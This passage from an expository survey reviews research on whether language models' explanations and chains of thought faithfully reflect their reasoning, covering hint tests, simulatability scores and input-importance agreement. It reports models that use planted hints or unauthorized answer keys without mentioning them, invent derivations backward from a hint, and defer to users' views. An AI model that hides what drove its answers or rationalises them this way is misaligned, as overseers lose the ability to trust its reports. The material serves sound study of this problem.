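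The model's argument changed to fit the biased answer, and someone who knew little about soccer could easily have accepted it. Turpin and colleagues reviewed 426 explanations that supported biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias. In a sample of unfaithful explanations, 73% supported the biased answer. The rest did not clearly support the answer they accompanied, so a careful reader might have noticed a problem with them.

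Because the explanations almost never mentioned the bias, Turpin and colleagues could measure unfaithfulness by the fall in accuracy, without reading every explanation. A fall of 36.3 points means that at least 36 in every 100 answers changed from right to wrong. They also applied the same bias throughout each experiment, whereas Atanasova and colleagues searched for a different insertion to expose unfaithfulness in each example. The accuracy figures are therefore better evidence of how often such a bias has an effect.

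A follow-up, *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024), increased the number of biases to nine and trained a model to reason in the same way with and without them. The training removes the cause of the unfaithful explanation, but it doesn't teach the model to report a bias that still affects it.

### Hints to reasoning models

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave similar hints to two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Some prompts mentioned that a Stanford professor had indicated an answer, and others included the answer in fake metadata. In more worrying versions, the researchers told the model that it had gained unauthorized access to a system and gave it the correct answer. They counted how often the chain of thought mentioned a hint that the model had used.

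Averaged across the types of hint, Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. For the group of hints that included unauthorized access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for DeepSeek-R1. The unfaithful chains were substantially longer than the faithful ones, so brevity does not explain the omissions. The models also tended to mention hints less often on harder questions.

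Chen's team then trained an earlier version of Claude on difficult mathematics and coding problems, rewarding it for correct results. They expected it to rely more on its reasoning and therefore to mention hints more often. The rate at which it mentioned them rose at first, by 63% on MMLU and 41% on GPQA in relative terms, but leveled off at 28% and 20%. In another experiment, they rewarded the model for following hints to wrong answers. It learned to do so on more than 99% of prompts, but in most of the test scenarios it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

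Some reasoning models have higher rates. Young gave six similar types of hint to 12 openly available models. When a hint influenced an answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged it between 39.7% of the time (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% of the time (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). The number of parameters a model used at a time explained only about 7% of the variation.

Acknowledgment rates also varied widely by type of hint. The models acknowledged 79.4% of the influential hints that involved unauthorized access to the answer key, but only 53.9% of those that cited a professor's opinion and 35.5% of those that claimed the model had given the same answer before. Young suggests that training may encourage models to flag ethical violations, but that admitting they deferred to an expert conflicts with their training to reason independently. The experiment did not test this explanation.

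Even the same model gets very different rates. Young's result for DeepSeek-R1 was almost twice Anthropic's. A third study, by Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested 11 models in December 2025 and got a lower figure again:

| Study | Responses counted | How the study detected a mention | Rate for DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Those in which the model used the hint | Whether the chain mentioned using the hint | 39% |
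| Young | Those that changed to the hinted wrong answer | A language model judged whether the chain depended on the hint | 74.8% |
| Mehta | All responses to questions with hints | Keywords | 32.3% |

Young's hints were more explicit than Anthropic's, the two studies judged responses by different criteria, and the model may have changed between them. Mehta's rate is not comparable with the other two, because it includes responses that the hint did not affect, in which the model had no influence to admit.

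The acknowledgment rate also doesn't show how often hints change answers. In Young's experiment, Qwen3.5-27B and MiniMax-M2.5 acknowledged influential hints at similar rates, 68.3% and 73.1%, but hints changed Qwen's answers 44.6% of the time and MiniMax's only 20.2% of the time. Together, these rates imply that a hint changed the answer without being acknowledged in roughly 14 of every 100 cases for Qwen and 5 of every 100 for MiniMax.

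### Asking the model directly

After each model answered, Mehta also asked whether it had noticed a hint and whether the hint had influenced it. The models mentioned hints unprompted in 20.7% of cases but confirmed noticing them in 99.4% when asked. Mehta concludes that models see the information and choose not to report it.

That conclusion is too strong, because the question was still in the conversation when the model had to say whether it contained a hint. The model could look again and find a hint that had played no part in its answer. Mehta's other results also show how easily a request for honesty produces false reports. When told to look for hints and report them before answering, models reported one every time in the main experiment, but they also reported one in 68.2% of 220 trials without a hint. Accuracy fell by 15.9 points under these instructions. Telling the models that someone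 was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) accounts for false reports by asking models "why did you answer X?" in equal numbers of cases where a hint had and had not affected the answer. An explanation is right only if it cites the hint when the hint affected the answer and leaves it out otherwise. Models without special training almost never cited the hint. When the hint was a user's stated opinion, Claude Opus, reading another model's transcript, blamed the opinion every time, so it identified all the affected answers but did no better than chance overall. Training on explanations improved a 397-billion-parameter model, which did as well as Opus across the hint tests, but did not improve an 8-billion-parameter model.

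Most of these experiments put the hint in the user's message, but an AI agent may instead find one in an email or file it opens. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested both placements with 15 openly available models, giving the cue either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call. In one scenario, about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, the cue revealed the user's politics. The cue was either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer them.

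Gema and colleagues checked whether each model stated that it had decided to fit its answer to the user's preference, which is a stricter test than whether it mentioned the cue. All 15 models stated this less often when the text came from a tool than when the same text was in the user's message, with drops ranging from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. They also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference. Misunderstanding the cues is unlikely to be the main reason, since each of the 11 models given a separate reading test identified the preferred side more than 80% of the time. With a second model as judge, every model's rate was higher, but the overall pattern was the same.

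Success with one kind of planted cause is weak evidence of success with another, as was also true of the shortcut words that Bastings and colleagues planted. A model that usually admits using a stolen answer key may still rarely mention that it tailored an answer to someone's emails.

### Unfaithful or incomplete?

Fazl Barez and others argued in *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) that results like these make a chain of thought unreliable as an explanation. A revised version, *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), lists four requirements for a faithful chain: its steps must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on the reasoning, the chain must disclose all the critical causes, and the reasoning should be sound. The third requirement, *completeness*, doesn't mean that a chain must describe every internal computation. But a hint that changed the answer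 is a critical cause, so a chain that doesn't mention it fails this requirement.

Their concern is partly practical. They used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought methods and found that 21.7% relied on the chain of thought as an account of the model's computation. Among 35 papers on medical AI, 14 did so.

Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava replied to the 2025 version in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability*. They use three kinds of evidence to argue that a chain of thought can describe real reasons and still omit the hint, and that hint tests often misclassify such incomplete chains as unfaithful.

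First, other tests give different results from the hint test. Zaman and Srivastava found that, on three sets of questions, at least 80% of the hint-influenced chains from three small models did not mention the hint. They then replaced these chains with three dots. This changed up to 60% of the answers, so those chains had affected the answers even though they did not mention the hint. The parameter-removal test of Tutek and colleagues classified at least half of the chains it could evaluate from Llama 3.2 3B as faithful.

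Second, they had the models answer each question many times. If an omission is due only to limited space, they argue, a mention should eventually appear. Let *n* be the number of responses that follow the hint and *c* the number of those that mention it. Their score is the chance that at least one of *k* responses, drawn from the *n*, contains a mention:

faithful@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

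Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* responses from *n*. With a hint from a professor, Gemma 3 4B scored close to 0.9 at *k* = 16, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. With hints in metadata or marked by black squares, the score hardly rose for any of the three.

This is weak evidence that the chains that don't mention the hint are merely incomplete. If 4 of 32 responses mention the hint, the score is 0.125 for one response and about 0.95 for sixteen, even though seven out of eight responses still hide the hint's influence. When only some responses mention the hint, the score must rise with *k*, regardless of why the others omit it. Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge the possibility that the model is only occasionally faithful, but they take the flat curves for the other hints as evidence against it, although a model that almost never mentions those hints would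 also produce flat curves.

The third argument is better. For chains that don't mention the hint, Zaman and Srivastava separate the hint's influence into two parts. Write *p*(prompt, chain) for the probability of the hinted answer:

direct effect = *p*(hint, original chain) − *p*(no hint, original chain)

indirect effect = *p*(no hint, hinted chain) − *p*(no hint, original chain)

The model writes the original chain without the hint and the hinted chain with it. In a hypothetical case, the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 with the original chain and no hint. Adding only the hint might raise this to 0.35, a direct effect of 0.25. Replacing the original chain with the hinted chain, still without the hint, might raise it from 0.10 to 0.45, an indirect effect of 0.35.

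The professor's hint had an indirect effect significantly different from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The chains therefore carried some of the hint's influence without mentioning it, as Macar and colleagues also found. The direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect with metadata and generally smaller with black squares.

This shows that the chains were not purely post-hoc, but not that they gave the real reasons for the answers. Any persuasive argument for (A) should make the model more likely to answer (A), including the false claim that Rooney's sentence uses a phrase that isn't used in soccer. In Siegel and colleagues' terms, the indirect effect is evidence of causal faithfulness, not explanatory faithfulness.

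The two sides rely on different tests from the older pair for rationales, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Barez and colleagues rely on the idea behind comprehensiveness, that an explanation should leave out nothing the prediction needed. By that standard, any direct effect of the hint counts against the chain, because the effect reaches the answer without passing through the text. Zaman and Srivastava rely mainly on sufficiency, which is whether the chain contains enough to produce the answer. The indirect effect measures how far the chain can move the model toward that answer when the hint is absent. A chain can pass one test and fail the other, a possibility that Atanasova and colleagues' separate tests already allowed for.

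The two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all chains are faithful. Barez and colleagues describe some chains that omit a shortcut as "lossy, not false", and call chains "actively misleading" only when they rationalize a hint. In one case they cite, the prompt for a trigonometry problem included the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that reached 4, but an analysis of its internal computation found that it had worked backward from the hint and invented an intermediate value of 0.8. The derivation would still be false if the model had mentioned the hint, so the problem is more than an omission.

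An omission therefore shows only that a chain is incomplete, and researchers need to examine what the chain does contain before calling it misleading. In a direct reply to Zaman and Srivastava, Barez and colleagues accept their warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but answer that any notable amount is still dangerous. That is a reason to be cautious about relying on chains of thought, but it does not help to interpret a rate such as 25% or 39%.

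Researchers still use the hint test to measure faithfulness. *CRoS* (2026), which proposes a training method, reports how often models acknowledge hints that changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Its questions are open-ended, so a model is unlikely to reach the hinted answer by chance, and it is more certain that the hint caused the change. But the score still treats every omission alike. Zaman and Srivastava would keep such scores as a measure of whether a model reports a known influence, and use other tests for whether the rest of its reasoning is real.

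## Can a reader predict a model's behaviour from its explanation?

Anyone who knows why a model gives its answers should be able to predict some of them. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed this as a test in *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). A model is *simulatable* to the extent that a person or another model can predict its outputs. An explanation is useful if it improves those predictions.

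Unlike the evaluations Jacovi and Goldberg had criticized, this test covers a model's wrong answers as well as its right ones and does not compare its explanations with human ones.

### Explanations that give away the answer

Hase and colleagues applied the test to free-text rationales in 2020, using a T5 model as the observer. They found that an explanation can help the observer predict the model's answer simply by restating it. For a question about where John found his old water hose, the explanation "garage is the only place where you can find old water hoses" showed the observer which option the model chose, but not why.

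They call an explanation *leaking* if the observer can predict the model's answer from the explanation alone. By their estimate, human explanations leaked about 85% of the time on CoS-E and 97% on e-SNLI. They did not consider this a fault, since a good explanation often makes the answer obvious. But it meant that a simple gain in accuracy could not distinguish a good explanation from a restated answer. They therefore measured the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and averaged the two:

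gain = share predicted correctly with the explanation − share predicted correctly without it

leakage-adjusted score = ½ (gain for leaking cases + gain for non-leaking cases)

Suppose an observer predicts a model's answers to ten questions, and eight of the ten explanations leak:

| Cases | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 leaking | 4 | 8 | +50 points |
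| 2 non-leaking | 2 | 1 | −50 points |
| All 10 | 6 | 9 | +30 points |

The explanations improved predictions by 50 points when they gave away the answer and worsened them by 50 points when they did not. The adjusted score is therefore ½ (50 − 50) = 0, although the unadjusted gain of 30 points makes the explanations look useful.

The example also shows two weaknesses of the adjustment. The two non-leaking cases determine half the score, so one more correct prediction there would raise the score from 0 to 25. The leaking half still rewards explanations for restating the answer. The observer gets all eight leaking cases right once it has seen the answer, so the 50-point gain measures only how many it could not guess beforehand, and eight explanations that stated only the answer would have earned the same gain.

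### Explaining an answer already given

Hase and colleagues compared human explanations with those from their four T5 designs. "Accuracy" in the table is how often the observer predicted the answer from the question and explanation together.

| Source of the explanation | e-SNLI accuracy | e-SNLI score | CoS-E accuracy | CoS-E score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.36% | 4.31 | 90.11% | 14.73 |
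| One model, explaining its chosen answer | 99.97% | 4.34 | 92.31% | −1.31 |
| One model, explaining without seeing its answer | 93.72% | −15.83 | 81.05% | −7.07 |
| Two models, with an explanation written for each possible answer | 99.84% | 6.74 | 88.53% | 10.32 |
| Two models, with one explanation written before the answer | 93.87% | 0.55 | 82.21% | 3.76 |

On CoS-E, the observer was most accurate when given explanations from the single model that explained its chosen answer, yet that model's adjusted score was below zero. Without the adjustment, its explanations would have seemed better than the human ones.

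Models that explained a given answer scored higher than the corresponding models that wrote explanations without seeing an answer, on both datasets and with all three random seeds. One likely reason is that an explanation written without the answer may support a different one. When the single model explained without seeing its answer, its non-leaking explanations tended to mislead the observer.

The "rationalization" that Rajani and colleagues had dismissed scored better on simulatability than what they called reasoning. The single model used for rationalization chose its answer before explaining it, so a post-hoc rationale can score well on this measure.

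The exact scores are less reliable than the ranking of these designs. When RoBERTa replaced T5 as the observer, the score for human explanations on e-SNLI fell from 4.31 to −1.09. Crowd workers' ratings of the explanations did not follow the adjusted score. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation alone revealed the answer.

Hase and colleagues also tried to train models to write explanations with higher scores. In one version, the model and the observer learned together, and each explanation earned

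reward = α × *p*(answer, given question and explanation) − (1 − α) × *p*(answer, given explanation alone)

where *p* is the probability that the observer assigns to the model's answer, and α was 0.8. An explanation that raises this probability to 0.9 with or without the question earns 0.72 − 0.18 = 0.54. If the probability is 0.9 with the question but only 0.4 without it, the explanation earns 0.72 − 0.08 = 0.64. So the reward favored explanations that did not leak, but only slightly.

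This training was unstable, and two of the four scores fell. A second method optimized a similar objective through gradients. It reduced leaking from 85.58% to 75.21% for one model on CoS-E, but only one of its four score changes was statistically significant.

### Measuring what a rationale adds

Later researchers tried to measure how much new information a rationale contains. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, start from a *vacuous* rationale, which merges the question and the answer into one sentence, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." They train one evaluator to predict the answer from this sentence and another to predict it from the sentence plus the real rationale:

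REV = log *p*(answer, given both) − log *p*(answer, given the vacuous sentence)

REV is about 0.47 (using natural logarithms) if the real rationale raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.8, and zero if it leaves the probability unchanged.

REV scores for early chains of thought on commonsense questions averaged 0.92 for GPT-3 and 0.99 for LaMDA, another large language model, although GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly and LaMDA only 59%. The chains mostly supported whichever answer the model gave, whether or not it was correct.

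*RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tries to remove the leak itself. A small network first learns to predict the answer from the rationale alone, and is then used to identify the words that reveal the answer. Another model rewrites those words to suit each possible answer. The evaluator trains on all the versions, so it learns to ignore the words that change. Jiang, Lu and colleagues tested the three measures on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that each require several facts. The measures use different scales, so the numbers are comparable only within a column.

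| Rationale | Leakage-adjusted score | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts collected by people | 0.024 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| The same facts plus the answer | undefined | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| Vacuous sentence | 0.131 | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| The answer alone | undefined | 0.147 | 0.038 |

The leakage-adjusted score ranks the vacuous sentence above the human facts. It is undefined when every rationale leaks, because it averages over leaking and non-leaking rationales and the second group is empty. REV gives its highest score to the bare answer. Only RORA ranks both sets of facts above both kinds of restatement.

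However, RORA and REV measure how well a rationale supports an answer. A model could write an informative rationale that had nothing to do with how it reached its answer, and the rationale would still score well on both measures. Both papers also use agreement with human ratings as evidence for their measure. That makes sense for judging the quality of an argument but, as Jacovi and Goldberg had argued, not for judging faithfulness.

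### Predicting answers to other questions

Another way to avoid leakage is to have the observer predict the model's answer to a different question. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) calls this *counterfactual simulatability*. GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, explaining that most Moroccans are Muslim and that people there do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect from this sensible explanation that GPT-4 would also say pork belly is hard to find there, but it answered that pork belly is not hard to find.

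Language models wrote up to ten follow-up questions for each explanation, and readers judged which answer, if any, the explanation implied. *Precision* is the share of implied answers that match the model's actual answers. If an explanation implies answers to six of ten questions and the model gives five of those answers, the explanation's precision is 5 ÷ 6, or about 83%. *Generality* measures how varied the questions with implied answers are.

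| Task | GPT-3.5, explaining first | GPT-3.5, explaining afterward | GPT-4, explaining first | GPT-4, explaining afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 77.3% | 76.8% | 81.1% | 83.9% |
| Choosing the response that people preferred | 86.3% | 85.2% | 93.0% | 91.5% |

Both tasks have two possible answers, so guessing would be right about half the time. Chen and colleagues had expected chains of thought to be more precise than explanations given after the answer, because the model conditions its answer on the chain of thought, but they found no clear difference. Explaining first had also brought no advantage on this kind of test in the 2020 experiments.

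The precision of explanations was almost unrelated to how plausible people rated them (a correlation of 0.012). Different raters' judgments correlated at 0.388, so disagreement among raters doesn't explain the missing relationship. Chen and colleagues concluded that training models to write explanations people approve of may not make those explanations more precise.

The hint test that Turpin and colleagues used is a special case of counterfactual simulatability in which the other question is the same question without the hint. If the explanation does not mention the hint, a reader has no reason to expect the answer to change when the hint is removed, and will be wrong whenever the hint caused the answer.

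### How much the explanation contributes

Precision alone doesn't show how much the explanation helped, since a reader might have predicted many of the answers from the first question and answer. Two 2026 studies therefore also measured predictions made without the explanation, as Hase and colleagues had in 2020.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that explanations helped both people and language models predict answers on StrategyQA. With explanations written after the answer, accuracy rose by 31.5 percentage points for a weaker judging model and 15.6 for a stronger one. With chains of thought, it rose by 30.2 and 14.9. Without explanations, the weaker judge's accuracy was as low as 40.5% on one set of yes-or-no questions, probably because judges could decline to predict. Some of the gain may therefore reflect a greater willingness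 to guess. The gains also depended on how the researchers altered the questions.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Most of their questions came from real records. A model might predict whether a patient has heart disease and explain why, after which five other models predicted its answer for a second patient who differed in at most two recorded features. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

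normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the normalized gain is 0.06 ÷ 0.20 = 30%.

Every model's explanations helped observers predict its behaviour, with normalized gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. But about 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. In one driving dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car continue into four men when swerving would have killed four women, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

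A failed prediction does not always mean that the explanation was false. If a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram, a reader still can't predict whether the model thinks a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill. Models also sometimes give different answers to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, Mayne and colleagues estimated that even an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would achieve a normalized gain of 77.8%. The gain with the explanations was 35.6%, so random variation accounts for some, but not most, of the shortfall.

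### Training models to write predictive explanations

Hase and Potts returned in 2026 to the goal of the 2020 training experiment, this time with counterfactual questions. Their method trains chains of thought that help another model, the simulator, predict how the first model would answer a related question:

1. Take a question with a hint in the prompt, and remove the hint to make the related question.
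2. Have the model reason about and answer both versions.
3. Show the simulator the hinted question with the model's reasoning and answer, and ask it to predict the answer without the hint.
4. If the prediction is wrong, have the model rewrite its reasoning, up to ten times, until the simulator predicts correctly.
5. Train the model toward reasoning that led to correct predictions and away from reasoning that did not.

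Restating the answer does not help here, because the simulator already has it. The training also does not discourage the model from following hints. It is meant to make the reasoning show when a hint changed the answer, without attributing the answer to the hint when it did not.

In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat a donut that her husband had saved, and the prompt adds that the user thinks the answer is no. Before training, gpt-oss-120b answered no and called the act minor. After training, it reasoned that most people would find the act unacceptable, added "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and still answered no. From the second explanation, a reader can predict that the model would have answered yes without the user's opinion.

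Hase and Potts scored reasoning by the geometric mean of how often the simulator detected that a hint had changed the answer and how often it correctly recognized that a hint had not. Reasoning that led the simulator to flag every hint as influential would therefore score zero. Training raised the score by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On SNLI, the simulator detected 87% of influential hints, up from 12%, and wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of the others. For Qwen3-235B-A22B, training produced a score 25 points higher than the best of several prompts. One of those prompts gave the model Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness.

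The gains were much smaller for more general questions. For these, a language model wrote a variant of each question, for example by changing "most" to "least". Hase and Potts kept the variants on which the simulator's own answer differed from the model's, so the simulator would have to rely on the reasoning. Its accuracy rose by about 2 points on SNLI and did not improve on MMLU. On two of the four main datasets, the improvement occurred because the model's answers became easier to predict even without the reasoning.

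That last result illustrates why a higher simulatability score is ambiguous. Pres and colleagues distinguish between training a model's descriptions to match its behavior and training its behavior to match its descriptions. Either can make the model more predictable and so raise the score, but only the first makes its explanations better accounts of what it was already doing.

Models that learned to report one kind of influence also did not always learn to report another. After training, they reported unfamiliar hints in favor of an answer much more often, but their combined score on hints against an answer, such as a fake code comment marking an option as incorrect, rose only from 53% to 57%. Hase and Potts trained separately for hints and general questions, and found no transfer between the two.

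*Would this change your answer?* reports that training on more varied data transfers more widely. Its pipeline searches real conversations for unexpected behavior and edits the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether such an edit would change their own behavior. The models also improved on hint tests, which were not in the training data. But training on full explanations gave the mixed results described earlier, so learning to predict an edit's effect did not reliably carry over to explaining it.

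### Accurate predictions from a wrong explanation

A reader can predict a model's behaviour perfectly from an explanation that misdescribes its computation. For example, a model might explain every addition by carrying digits but actually use another method that gives the same sums. A reader who follows the explanation will predict every answer correctly, and no test question would reveal that the explanation is wrong.

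In other cases, the right questions would expose an unfaithful explanation, but the experimenter may not ask them. A model might judge loan applications by postal code but explain its decisions by income. If wealthy applicants nearly all live in the same areas, the explanation will predict most decisions. Only exceptions, such as a wealthy applicant in a poor area, would reveal the problem. Drawing test cases from real records, as Mayne and colleagues did, keeps them realistic but may include few such exceptions.

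Mayne and colleagues' own results suggest that much of an explanation's predictive value need not come from the model's knowledge of itself. They replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The replacement's author had no access to the first model's computation, but its explanations were nearly as useful:

| Model family | Normalized gain, own explanations | Normalized gain, another family's explanations |
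|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Mayne and colleagues emphasize that the model's own explanations were better in every family, and take this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. But the replacement explanations still provided 88% to 95% of the gain. Most of that gain could come from any sensible account of why someone might give the answer, if the models use broadly similar criteria.

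The trained chains of thought have the same limitation. After training, gpt-oss-120b's reasoning about the donut correctly implied that the user's opinion had changed its answer. It also described the model first judging the act unacceptable and then deferring to the user. The simulator's success confirms that the opinion influenced the answer, but the simulator would have done just as well if the model had settled on "no" from the start and learned to write the rest of the reasoning.

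*Would this change your answer?* limits its explanations to claims about behavior that experiments can test, and does not treat them as accounts of internal computation. It also found that information about a model's internals may not help with prediction. A model that predicted the effects of prompt edits did no better with any of three tools for interpreting activations than with the conversation alone. One tool, which describes activations in words, explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behavior. Chen and colleagues give the extreme case of a model's raw parameters, which are a perfectly faithful account of the model but which no person could use to predict an answer.

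## Do the answer and the explanation depend on the same parts of the input?

An explanation cannot be faithful, however sensible it sounds, if the process that produced it is unconnected to the process that produced the model's answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore devised two tests of whether these processes were associated in their self-rationalizing T5 models. They considered association necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. The models passed both tests on e-SNLI and on both versions of CoS-E, which was the most encouraging result about free-text rationales before 2022.

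### Adding noise to the input

A language model represents each input word as a list of numbers called an embedding. In the *robustness equivalence* test, Wiegreffe's team added random noise with a mean of zero to every embedding and gradually increased its variance. If associated processes produce the answers and rationales, both should get worse at about the same level of noise. If only one got worse, the two processes could not be strongly associated.

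They measured the accuracy of the answers and counted how many changed. They scored the rationales as in their pipeline experiments, by how much a second model's accuracy changed when it read the rationale as well as the question.

On the first version of CoS-E, both answers and rationales were robust to noise with a variance of up to 15 but failed by 20. Without noise, the model answered the hamburger question with "have fun" and explained that "having fun is the only thing that people are trying to do". At a variance of 10, it gave the same answer and explained that eating a hamburger with friends is fun. At 20, it gave none of the three possible answers and wrote "a hamburger is a hamburger".

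This result is weaker than it looks, because strong noise damaged the model's ability to write. It often failed to produce the marker that separates the answer from the rationale, so accuracy fell to zero instead of the one in three expected from guessing. Such damage would probably make even two unconnected processes in the same network fail together. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, saw a similar problem when they added noise to the embeddings of a newer model, Gemma 2. The model gave the two possible answers about equal probability, which suggests that the noise had disrupted how it processed the task instead of removing particular information.

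T5 also generates its answer first and uses that answer to generate the rationale, so even a purely post-hoc rationale would tend to change whenever the answer did. Another problem is that the rationale score measures support for the correct answer, so, as Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge, a low score can result from wrong answers as well as from poor rationales.

In one example, the question is what a computer might cause when a person uses it to talk to their granddaughter. The model answered "stress" (the correct answer was "happiness") and explained that "a computer is used to communicate with a granddaughter". It kept both the answer and the point of the explanation at noise variances up to 15, and lost both at 20. The example passes the test, but the explanation gives no reason why the computer would cause stress.

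Parcalabescu and Frank later criticized the tests because Wiegreffe's team had not set in advance how similar the two breakdowns had to be, or how many important words the answer and rationale had to share.

### Masking the important words

The second test, *feature importance agreement*, asks more directly whether the answer and the rationale depend on the same words. Wiegreffe's team measured each input word's importance with gradients:

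importance of word *i* = Σₖ ‖∇ᵢ ℓₖ‖₁

Here ℓₖ is the model's raw score for the *k*th word of its output. The gradient ∇ᵢ ℓₖ gives how strongly that score responds to a tiny change in each number of word *i*'s embedding, and ‖ ‖₁ adds up these responses, ignoring their signs. For example, responses of 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1 add up to 0.6. Summing these totals over the words of the answer gives word *i*'s importance for the answer, and summing them over the words of the rationale gives its importance for the rationale.

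They then adapted the remove-and-retrain method:

1. Rank the input words by their importance for the answer.
2. Mask the top 10%, 20% or 30% of words in every training and test example.
3. Train a new model on the masked examples and measure the quality of its rationales.
4. Compare this with a model trained after masking the same share of random words.
5. Repeat the procedure in the other direction, masking the words that matter for the rationale and measuring the accuracy of the answers.

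On all three datasets, masking the words that mattered for the answer damaged the rationales more than masking random words did. On the first version of CoS-E, masking the words that mattered for the rationale also lowered answer accuracy more than masking random words did, but less than masking the words that mattered for the answer.

Beating random masking is an easy test to pass. In the hamburger question, "hamburger" and "friends" matter far more than "a" and "with" for almost anything one could write about it, so two separately trained networks, one for answering and one for explaining, would probably also agree better than chance on which words matter. Even the T5 model's gradients for the answer and the rationale differed visibly on this question. The answer depended heavily on the words "have fun" in the list of choices, while the rationale depended more evenly on the whole input,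 with peaks at words such as "trying".

Both tests also measure a model's average behavior over a dataset, so passing them is only weak evidence that any particular rationale is faithful.

### Scoring the agreement for each explanation

Parcalabescu and Frank developed CC-SHAP, a measure that scores each explanation individually using Shapley values from game theory. An input word's Shapley value is the average change in an output word's probability when the input word is added to different selections of the other input words. The number of possible selections doubles with each extra word, so Parcalabescu and Frank sampled some of them, which still took about four minutes per example.

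They turn each value into a share of the total influence:

contribution of word *j* = φⱼ ÷ Σᵢ |φᵢ|

For an explanation, they average these contributions over all the words the model generates. This gives one list of contributions for the answer, *a*, and one for the explanation, *e*. The score is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

CC-SHAP = Σⱼ *a*ⱼ*e*ⱼ ÷ (√Σⱼ *a*ⱼ² × √Σⱼ *e*ⱼ²)

If three input words contribute 0.6, 0.3 and −0.1 to an answer, and 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 to its explanation, the score is 0.32 ÷ (0.678 × 0.735) ≈ 0.64. A score of 1 means that the words contributed in the same proportions, and 0 means that the two patterns were unrelated.

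The 11 models tested mostly scored close to zero. On e-SNLI, explanations given after the answer scored between −0.11 and 0.18. Models trained to follow instructions usually scored higher than the versions without that training. LLaMA 2 7B, for instance, rose from −0.11 to 0.13. Larger models did not score consistently higher than smaller ones. The measure also works for chains of thought. GPT-2's chains of thought had the highest score on ComVE, 0.35, although its accuracy of 49% was no better than guessing, so a model can evidently score high on consistency without answering accurately.

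A faithful explanation can still get a low score, although Parcalabescu and Frank treat similar contributions as a necessary condition for faithfulness. An explanation is a full sentence, and some input words affect only how the model phrases it. The score averages over every word of the explanation, so it counts those influences as disagreement.

The score also depends on the method used to measure importance. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, compared more than 85,000 answers with 428,000 explanations from two Llama models. They measured importance with LIME, which perturbs the input, and with layer integrated gradients, which add up gradients along a path from an uninformative input to the real one. They then compared the results by cosine similarity and by rank correlation, which considers only the order of the words. These are the averages on ECQA,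 a set of commonsense questions:

| Model | Importance method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | LIME | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Integrated gradients | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | LIME | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Integrated gradients | 0.02 | 0.39 |

The same model's explanations can look almost unrelated to its answers or moderately well aligned with them, depending on the importance method. The model wrote five explanations for each answer, and the two methods ranked the same one as best aligned only about 20% of the time, which is the rate expected by chance.

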